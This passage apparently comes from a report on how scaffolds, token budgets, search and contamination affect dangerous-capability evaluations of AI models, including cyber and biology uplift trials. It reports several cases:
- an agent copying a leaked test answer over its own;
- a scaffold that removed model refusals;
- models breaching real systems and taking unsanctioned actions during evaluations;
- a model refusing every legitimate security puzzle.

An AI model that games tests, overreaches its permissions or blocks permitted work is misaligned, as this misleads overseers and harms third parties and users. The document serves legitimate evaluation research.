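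OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it restricted work on Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to expand its testing and slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

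The further tests led OpenAI to believe that the model met the Critical threshold, as the company announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

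OpenAI therefore began restricting work on Astra 25 days before it reached its finding. If it had waited, a model with Critical capabilities would have spent those weeks under weaker security. This is a good argument for acting early, but one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms will be right.

The two cases also differ in how easily testing could resolve the doubt. A cyberattack in a simulated network either works or fails, so a few more weeks of tests could produce a clear answer. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Doubts like Anthropic's may therefore last much longer, and so would any safeguards that depended on them.

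### A rule that no test can satisfy

One objection is that a developer can never rule out a capability at every possible budget, so if safeguards apply whenever a capability remains possible, they apply to every model, including weak ones. A developer that spends heavily on tests would then have the same duties as one that runs none, so it would have no reason to pay for testing. The public would also lose the information that tests provide about which dangers are growing.

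Unnecessary safeguards also do harm. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs of the attack puzzles, which are public exercises that security researchers use legitimately. It refused at some point in 5 of 93 runs of the defence test. If every model had to behave this way, people who protect networks would lose useful tools, although few would notice a difference in purely defensive work.

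The reply defeats the absolute form of the rule, but a developer can act on doubt without requiring certainty. In one workable version, a developer could treat a capability as absent if the model scored well below the threshold and the curve stayed flat up to a budget larger than the relevant attackers'. If the curve was rising or the score was close to the threshold, the developer would apply safeguards until better tests settled the matter. Developers would then have a reason to test, because they could avoid safeguards by showing that their models didn't need them. Like the first view, this version depends on the attacker's budget, which is difficult to estimate.

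Irregular's measure of cost per success could help with that estimate. It divides the cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. On hard tasks, the figure falls at first as larger budgets produce more successes, then rises when the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless attempts. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. A thrifty attacker would choose that budget too, but an attacker with one valuable target might pay ten times as much. For a safety decision, it is more useful to know the budget at which a success would cost more than the attacker could gain from it, or more than hiring a skilled person to do the work.

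A rule that rewards flat curves gives developers a reason to produce them. Turning off context compaction, allowing only one answer or limiting the number of steps can each flatten a curve even when the token limit is high. A regulator that accepted flat curves as evidence would have to specify these settings too, and ask an outside tester to try to make the curve rise again.

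## How much code execution and agent scaffolds add

Context compaction, step limits and the number of answers a model may submit are settings of the scaffold. A larger token budget lets the model work in its scaffold for longer, so even a large budget may add little if the scaffold is poor. Testers therefore need to know how much of a score comes from the scaffold, and whether a better one would have revealed a dangerous ability that theirs did not.

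### The agent loop

Nearly all scaffolds repeat the same cycle:

1. The scaffold puts together an input for the model, containing the task, a description of the tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. Software outside the model runs the command, usually on an isolated computer.
4. The scaffold adds the output, or the error message, to the record.
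5. If the model has submitted an answer or used up its steps, tokens or time, the attempt ends. Otherwise the cycle starts again.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes a scaffold as three procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* selects what the model sees, *U* carries out its actions and updates the state of the task, and *T* decides when the attempt ends. An agent is a model *m* combined with a scaffold *h*, and a test scores the two together. A fault in any of the three procedures can therefore look like a lack of ability in the model. If *C* cuts an error message short, the model may repeat the error, and if *T* allows only ten actions, no model can pass a task that needs twelve.

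The simplest scaffold in wide use is ReAct, in which the model writes down a thought before each action.

### What running code adds

If a model doing arithmetic in text gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The model can avoid this risk by writing a short program to do the arithmetic, as in the rainfall example, provided the program is correct.

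Running code also lets the model check its work. If each draft of a program independently has a 60% chance of working, and the model can see when one fails, it has a 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, chance of succeeding within three drafts. Checking and retrying is well suited to security puzzles. *InterCode* (2023), which turned a set of them into a test for agents, notes that people and agents rarely solve one on the first try.

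How much code execution and scaffolds add depends on how informative their output is. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of models paired with different scaffolds, found that models repaired their errors successfully when the scaffold returned usable feedback. Models often missed real errors when they checked their final answers against criteria they had made up.

A strong model can use code to build tools for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a trial in which Astra could run its own programs while playing. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

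Models that do equally well on direct questions can differ greatly in how well they build a program or other method for doing a task at scale. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on extracting details from product listings. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored about 0.44 out of 1 when they read one listing at a time. Each model then got millions of listings and a budget far too small to read them one by one, so it had to build a method that used less of the budget, such as a program. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.405 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.154. A tester can't predict from scores on direct questions alone how much code execution will add.

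### What else a scaffold can add

Scaffold builders have extended the basic loop with written plans, stored notes, specialised tools, ways of choosing among proposed actions, and teams of models.

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested some of these additions separately. They began with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that offers only a command line, and had it build whole software projects. Tools for reading, editing and finding files gave some of the most consistent gains. Subagents (extra copies of the model with a separate record and a limited job) did too when their jobs fitted the test, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. Subagents with general roles, such as "architecture design", could lower the score. All the additions together raised the score by 7.4 points for one model and 6.2 for another.

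Memory management can help or hurt. In the same study, compressing the record sometimes made results worse. But a model with room for only 20,000 tokens has little choice but to compress, and Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which better memory management nearly doubled a small model's score under that limit. Performance also depends on what the scaffold keeps. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes an earlier system that gave an agent a summary, based on game theory, of the attack routes it had already mapped. Its success rate on simulated networks rose from 20.0% to 42.9%.

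METR's Triframe scaffold combines planning with answer selection. Before each step, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs only the highest-rated action.

In the security scaffold ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns jobs to subagents, with up to eight running at once in the trials reported in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). The study attributes the differences in results between ARTEMIS and other scaffolds running the same model to the scaffolding. Part of the difference was that models that refused the work under two other scaffolds did not refuse under ARTEMIS. A scaffold can therefore remove some refusals without fine-tuning, and a tester who compares scaffolds on a model that refuses may mistake fewer refusals for greater skill.

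### Capture-the-flag puzzles in 2024

The best-known case of a scaffold overturning a low score comes from InterCode, a set of 100 high-school-level capture-the-flag exercises. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81. That September, a more elaborate agent, EnIGMA, solved 72 of the 100, and its developers credited much of this result to special interactive tools.

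*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, December 2024) reported that an agent solved 81 of 85 puzzles (95%) without those tools. The agent used ReAct with an added planning step, had common security software installed and got up to five attempts at each puzzle. The researchers' scores had risen steadily over weeks of work, which they took as a sign that the ability had been easy to elicit all along.

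The jump from 29% to 95% reflects several changes, including different models and different sets of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 puzzles, mostly because they needed internet resources the agent could not reach. If EnIGMA had solved none of those 15, its 72 successes would be 85% of the remaining puzzles.

A fairer comparison keeps the model fixed. In the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. The improved scaffold, using only GPT-4o, solved 79 with five attempts. The scaffold and tools accounted for the 36 additional puzzles, even with half as many attempts.

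Turtayev and colleagues tested which changes mattered by altering one feature at a time in their best agent, which used the stronger o1-preview for planning.

| Change to the best agent | Puzzles solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| A smaller model for thoughts and actions | 71 |
| No enforced format for commands and answers | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
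| No extra software installed | 78 |
| 10 seconds for each command instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| GPT-4o for planning instead of o1-preview | 79 |

Apart from the choice of model, removing a format that prevented malformed commands lowered the agent's score the most. METR would probably call such errors spurious failures. Most of the other removals lowered the score by three or four puzzles each, which may be little more than chance. Yet the original scaffold did far worse, so when one improvement was removed, the others probably compensated. A tester who removes improvements one at a time could wrongly conclude that scaffolding hardly matters.

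The models may also have seen some solutions in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, so the puzzles may have been easy, but the researchers could not rule out memorization.

### Comparisons of finished scaffolds

Replacing a weak scaffold with a competent one clearly helped in 2024. The choice between competent scaffolds seems to matter much less, at least in programming, where most of the later evidence comes from.

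AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared a basic ReAct agent with the best scaffolds that outsiders had built for SWE-bench, a software repair test. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and had begun to narrow by the end of 2025. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

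METR's standard scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, are simpler than commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by a METR researcher, tests whether using the simpler scaffolds lowers METR's time-horizon estimates. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

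The transcripts suggest why the products did not perform better. The products are designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a plan even after finding that it led to a poor answer. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the estimate, but the researcher thought that small changes to both products could bring moderate gains.

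A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. Liu and Han measured both by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from a later version of SWE-bench, and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the typical comparison, and rerunning the same scaffold altered the same share. No scaffold consistently did best. Averaged over four models on a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, though one sends the model far more text than the other.

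The choice of scaffold did make a large difference with some models. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't resume replies that had hit an output limit. With a DeepSeek model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

These results also matter for deciding whether to combine scaffolds. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* examines whether different scaffolds fail on different security challenges. If they do, running several would uncover more than running the best one. But Liu and Han found that the tasks a scaffold alone solved in one run differed from those it alone solved in the next. Before concluding that a mixture of scaffolds adds ability, a tester should give a single scaffold the same total number of attempts.

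The evidence again suggests that scaffolds have a modest effect on AI research tasks. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three leading models on long research and development tasks in three scaffold settings. When only the best of three attempts counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 across settings. The average over attempts changed by up to 0.055, so the scaffold mostly affected how reliably a model did well. A developer who wants to know the most a model can do could learn nearly as much from any of the three settings, provided it ran the test several times.

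### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

A model can score very differently with two scaffolds even when both work. In an example from outside dangerous-capability testing, ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, both on the same day in September 2026. The scores reflect how few actions the model needed compared with people.

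The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
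| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. Extra inference compute does not explain the gap, because the run that scored 99.9% cost less (about $19,000) than the run that scored 62.7% (about $26,000).

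OpenAI had described the likely cause in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. Once the record grew long enough, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

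ARC Prize defends reporting both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Mixing the two can mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

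Government testers face the same choice. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates trends using a simple scaffold and a low token cap so that results stay comparable over time, and AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do. A simple scaffold is sensible for measuring a trend, but a decision about whether a model needs safeguards should use the higher score, because an attacker who uses the developer's product also gets its memory features.

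### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Evaluators disagree about whether stronger models need less scaffolding or make better use of it. With each new generation of models, a tester who uses a simple scaffold will miss less of what the models can do in the first case and more in the second.

Several results suggest that stronger models need less scaffolding. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a benchmark on which weaker models were more sensitive to the scaffold. Hu and colleagues examined public results for software repair and found that a more advanced scaffold, OpenHands, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model. In the tests by Liu and Han, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every run, whichever scaffold it used. A plausible reason is that newer models plan, check their work and recover from errors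 without a scaffold prompting them to.

In the same study by Hu and colleagues, however, only the more capable models could exploit the complex scaffold when agents had to build whole projects or carry out open-ended work.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general research tasks that require browsing and reading files. Contrary to his prediction, stronger models were not less sensitive to the scaffold. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points on the harder questions, more than any other model's, but by only 3 points on the easier ones.

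Those figures exclude runs spoiled by a software defect. When the spoiled runs are counted as failures, the gap for Opus on the harder questions is 14 points, smaller than the gap for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The ReAct baseline also used a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only 6 points.

Both studies switched off the models' reasoning modes, which weakens the case further. A scaffold that makes a model plan may be replacing thinking the model would otherwise have done unprompted, so the benefit could be smaller with reasoning on.

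A model whose score varies more between scaffolds doesn't necessarily benefit more from them. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the scores of GLM-5.1, a weaker model, barely changed between scaffolds. But Codex is a rival company's scaffold, so Claude may have been badly matched with it rather than unusually good at using Claude Code.

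The difficulty of the task may explain much of the disagreement. A model that already passes 95% of tasks can gain at most five points from any scaffold, so studies that use nearly solved tests will suggest that scaffolds no longer matter. Starace's results on easier and harder questions fit this pattern, as do Hu and colleagues' results on repair tasks and open-ended projects. Dangerous-capability tests are most useful when a model is only beginning to succeed, which is also when a scaffold has the most room to improve its score. The evidence that strong models make better use of scaffolding is weak, but it is strong enough that testers shouldn't assume the gap between scores with and without a scaffold will close by itself.

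### Scaffolds that fit one test or one model

A tester improves a scaffold by watching it fail and changing it. Some changes help in general, such as a longer time limit. Others help only with the tasks the tester was watching, such as advice to look first in the folder that contains the answers to those puzzles. A scaffold full of such advice is overfitted, so its score on those tasks is too high, and it may do worse than a plain loop on new tasks.

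Entrants in ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 competition could practise on public games, but the leaderboard used different ones. The developer of one leading entry warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results, according to ARC Prize (2026). His best run had all the extra scaffolding turned off.

Chance can have the same effect as overfitting. Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one unchanged agent had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If a tester tries ten variations on a scaffold that make no real difference and keeps the best, its score will on average beat the mean by about 1.54 standard deviations, or at least 2.3 points. METR's separate test set protects against both problems, as long as the tester uses it only once.

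Overfitting usually makes a score too high, but a scaffold tuned for one model can also make another model's score too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a tester who used either scaffold for both models would underestimate one of them.

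Training is one cause of this fit between model and scaffold. Developers train a model inside a scaffold, and the model learns habits that suit that scaffold's tools and prompts. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned in one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

Mu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, separates two quantities that an ordinary comparison of scaffolds mixes together: the ceiling, which is the best result any model could reach in a given scaffold, and the mismatch, which is how much worse a particular model does because it has not learned to use that scaffold. A new scaffold can have a higher ceiling than the original and still score lower at first. In Mu's experiments, every such scaffold overtook the original after further training. An attacker with the model's weights could do that training, so a tester who rejects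 a scaffold after one poor result may be discarding the one that would eventually be most dangerous.

A scaffold can also lose points simply because it is poorly connected to the test. One scaffold in a study that Liu and Han cite scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. METR's researcher found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers from the commercial scaffolds because the answers contained extra spaces or line breaks. A tester who tries a new scaffold should examine its failures before deciding it doesn't help. Testing with both the developer's own scaffold and a general one would also catch many bad matches between model and scaffold, but would roughly double the cost.

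### Set-ups that few testers have compared

Most of these comparisons involve programming or general computer work, and their results may not apply to biology and chemistry. AISI gave models web search and specialist software for a biological design task. The models could find the data they needed without being told exactly what to look for, but they struggled to complete the design from start to finish. Controlled comparisons that would show how much such software contributes are hard to find. They would require running the same model with and without the software, and perhaps with the better tools that a professional laboratory uses.

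Long-running teams of agents are another gap in the evidence. The ARTEMIS trials had fewer than three subagents working at once on average, and the subagents in the study by Hu and colleagues reported back after at most 50 rounds. A well-funded group could run dozens of agents for weeks, with shared notes and a division of labour. Such a team might repeat one model's mistakes at greater expense, or it might finish projects that no single attempt could. Short trials with a few agents can't show which would happen.

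Evaluators also never see some scaffolds. Among public ones, Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular products. These changes may matter less than their pace suggests, since 35 successive releases of one product brought no significant gain with the model held fixed. But those releases were for ordinary programming. A developer's internal research system, or a scaffold that criminals have built for a particular kind of attack, could differ much more from what testers use. In 2024, AISI offered to buy or license scaffolds from outside to avoid underestimating models, but people who had built one for crime were unlikely to apply.

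## What search, retrieval and live internet access add

Anyone who builds a scaffold to commit a crime will probably connect it to the internet, since doing so costs almost nothing. Testers often omit or restrict the connection because a model that can search may find the answers to the test, and one that can act online may damage other people's systems. Testers then need to know how much a restricted connection lowers the model's score.

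### From query to answer

When a model searches the web, it usually goes through five steps:

1. **Query.** The model turns the question into search terms.
2. **Search.** A search engine returns a ranked list of pages with a short extract from each.
3. **Selection.** The model chooses which pages to open.
4. **Insertion.** Software reads the chosen pages, often shortens them, and adds the text to the model's input.
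5. **Answer.** The model answers from the text and from what it learned in training, or it searches again.

If each of the first four steps works 90% of the time, useful text reaches the model in about 66% of cases (0.9⁴). A low score with search may therefore come from a poor search engine or a page reader that can't open certain files, and the tester has to read the transcripts to find out.

Testers can give a model three kinds of access:

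| Set-up | What the model can reach | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed document library | A chosen collection that stays the same | Every model gets the same sources, and others can repeat the test | It lacks whatever the testers left out |
| Filtered web search | Web pages, except blocked sites or pages after a certain date | It is close to what ordinary users have | The filter misses some answers and removes some useful pages |
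| Live internet | Any site, often with the ability to download software, fill in forms and send commands | It is closest to what an outside actor has | The model can find the answers and can affect third parties |

### What search can and cannot mend

Search helps most when the model lacks a fact, either because it is obscure or newer than the training data. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test built from facts less than 90 days old. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the models scored about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of the same kind that people found about equally hard. Memory probably accounted for some of the models' success on the older test.

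Search helps much less with tacit skill, the practical knowledge people gain by doing a job. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of a model that could browse the web. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but it gave wrong details that could set somebody with moderate experience back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They also judged that beginners would still need laboratory skills and critical judgement.

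A model that finds conflicting sources still has to decide which one to believe. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% and the older o3 with browsing scored 95.4%. When OpenAI looked into the difference, it found cases where ChatGPT agent's more thorough research had turned up possible errors in the marking scheme, for example where Wikipedia may have been wrong. More thorough research can therefore lower a model's score when the marking scheme is wrong.

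### Scores with and without search

The cleanest way to measure what search adds is to run one model on the same questions with search on and off. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source research agent, on six sets of medical and biological questions.

| Question set | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
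|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 15 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist medical exams) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 biomedical questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 3 |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2 |

Search could add little on MMLU and MedQA because the model could already answer most of the questions without it. These are ordinary exam questions, and the agent is a modified version of a fairly small model, which leaves more gaps in knowledge for search to fill than a leading model would. Some of the gains also came from leaked answers.

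OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent were closer to the dangers that concern developers, and the results varied with the type of question. On 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the helpful-only version with browsing did no better than earlier models. Browsing somewhat improved performance on unpublished questions about tacit knowledge, including questions that a person could answer only by finding the right paper or knowing people in the field.

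The largest difference was on ten very hard biology questions that the non-profit SecureBio had chosen because they depended on a thorough search of the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. This is weak evidence that search helps with obscure facts. The two models also differed in ways other than their ability to search, and SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong. If o3 had a 15% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get four or more right about one time in 20.

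In cybersecurity, browsing seems to have added much less, since it rarely helped gpt-oss with security puzzles. But a model can look up little about a puzzle with a made-up flaw, so that result may understate how much search would help a model attack widely used software with published documentation.

Many published scores don't indicate whether the model could search. The Future of Life Institute table of 2025 models lists only Anthropic as reporting tool use in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as reporting it in cybersecurity tests.

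### What a person could do without the model

Comparing a model with and without search measures how much search improves elicitation. To measure added risk, testers need to compare a person who has the model with a person who has only ordinary internet access, since nearly everyone has that already. Releasing a high-scoring model adds little danger if anyone could find its answers online in ten minutes.

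Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three groups for such studies: people working with conventional tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They define harmful capability uplift as *U* = *H*₊/*H*, where *H*₊ is people's performance with the AI and *H* is their performance without it. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed with both the internet and a model, *U* is 2. Without internet access, the first group's success rate might fall to 2%, which would raise *U* to 10 without any change in the model.

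The ratio can also mislead when success is rare. An increase from 1 to 5 successes per 1,000 attempts gives a *U* of 5, as does an increase from 10% to 50%, but the second produces a hundred times as many extra successes. Testers should report both rates along with the ratio.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that modelled producing a virus. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks.

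The internet-only group could use search engines, databases and videos, and read forums. The researchers blocked every known AI tool for this group, including AI summaries in search results. The other group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the language model cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

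Other measures leaned towards a modest benefit:

- In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. The difference just missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059).
- The language-model group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A model that pooled all five tasks, which the researchers built after seeing the low completion rates, put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

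The trial was too small for its primary endpoint because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models. At the rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A new trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

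Even so, the result is evidence against using high scores on written tests to measure what beginners can do. The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks, but most novices with access to them still didn't complete the work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Participants also had trouble getting good help from the models, which often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences, and 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image to a model.

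The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 for most of the study, and GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the weaknesses that held participants back, and that people may become better at using models. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A trial from 2025 can't show whether present models would help novices considerably more or whether a lack of practical skill would still stop most of them.

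A baseline of internet access without AI lets a trial measure how much language models add in total. A developer deciding on one release may instead want to compare it with models that people already have, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But if each new model raises people's success rate by 10% relative to the previous one, ten releases multiply that rate by about 2.6, while each comparison with the previous model shows only a small change. Keeping a group without AI in the trials allows evaluators to measure the accumulated change.

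### When the answers are online

If a test's questions and answers are on the web, a model with search may find them and copy the answers, which a bare model can't do. Keeping the test out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model reads the answers during the test.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity. On about 3% of the questions in three public tests, the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted that instead. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%, which lowers the score on a whole test by only about half a percentage point.

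Leaks can be far more common than that. Wang and colleagues found that Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of MedMCQA questions. It scored about 95% on those questions and about 85% on the rest. The leaks added about 2.5 points to its overall score if it would otherwise have done as well on the leaked questions as on the rest, or about 5.5 points if it would have done only as well as it did without search. Under either assumption, leaks don't explain most of the 15-point gain from search.

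A high leak rate doesn't always inflate the score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions but scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added at most two points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Perplexity's agents scored about the same whether or not they could search. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern in training data, where leaked questions raised scores on some tests but had little effect on MMLU.

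A small amount of contamination can still matter when a score is near a threshold. On a test of errors in published laboratory protocols, OpenAI first reported 43% for helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert score of 42%. After OpenAI removed more contamination, the model's score fell below the expert median. Anyone using that median as a warning threshold would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two results.

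Testers sometimes want to measure a model's ability to find information online. An attacker who can look up a published account of a software flaw will do so, and a model that does the same is showing a real capability. The score is misleading only when the page exists because somebody published the test. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) makes a similar distinction for security puzzles. Copying the hidden text from a published solution doesn't count as solving the puzzle, but it is legitimate for a model to learn from the solution to a different puzzle.

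### What blocking costs

To prevent cheating, evaluators can block the sites that hold the answers. For the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to search for sites with solutions or source code for any of their security puzzles, repeated the search several times and blocked every site it found. They also blocked any page that contained a puzzle's hidden text or, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating afterwards.

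Blocking on this scale also removes legitimate help, since a site with the solution to one puzzle may also contain hundreds of general lessons. The trade-off is sharper in biology. For the test on published protocols, OpenAI blocked protocols.io, among other sources, because the model could have compared the faulty protocol with the original. A real user could make that comparison too. The test therefore measures whether the model can find an error by reasoning, and understates how well a person with the model and a browser could correct one.

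Narrower filters let answers through. Hugging Face requires users to register for some datasets, but third parties download and repost them, sometimes after removing the marker text that developers use to recognise test data. When Han and colleagues excluded pages published after a test's release, scores on two of the three tests fell, so some of the help had come from later pages. Those pages may have contained leaked answers or useful new information, and a date filter removes both. The filter also depends on websites giving correct dates.

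A fixed library can also leak test answers. Valyu Deep Research appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test whose questions came from PubMed articles, but it found no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions.

Testers can sometimes report a range of scores instead of deciding which suspicious successes to exclude. They score the model once with all of them counted and once with all of them removed. OpenAI found that its deep research model stayed below the High threshold in cybersecurity even with all of them counted, so the exact amount of cheating didn't affect the decision. If the threshold falls between the two scores, testers have to read the transcripts and judge each suspicious success.

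Unpublished questions are a better solution where testers have the resources to produce them. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses 52 protocols that experts had used in their own laboratories and that don't appear online. Models can then search the whole web, as a real user would, without finding the answers. But outsiders can't check the quality of questions they can't see, and the questions become less secret each time a model is tested on them. A model with search may paste part of a question into a search engine, and testers may put the question online themselves by publishing the model's logs.

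### When a test reaches other people's computers

Live internet access can contaminate a test's results, and it can also let the model harm people who have nothing to do with the test. How much harm the model can do depends on its tools. A browser that only fetches pages has little effect on outside systems, but a command line with a network connection lets the model probe servers, upload files or run an attack.

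In 2026, besides the OpenAI incidents described earlier, models breached real systems during evaluations run by other developers and by contractors. The UK AI Security Institute saw models take unsanctioned actions in its own runs, and Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations.

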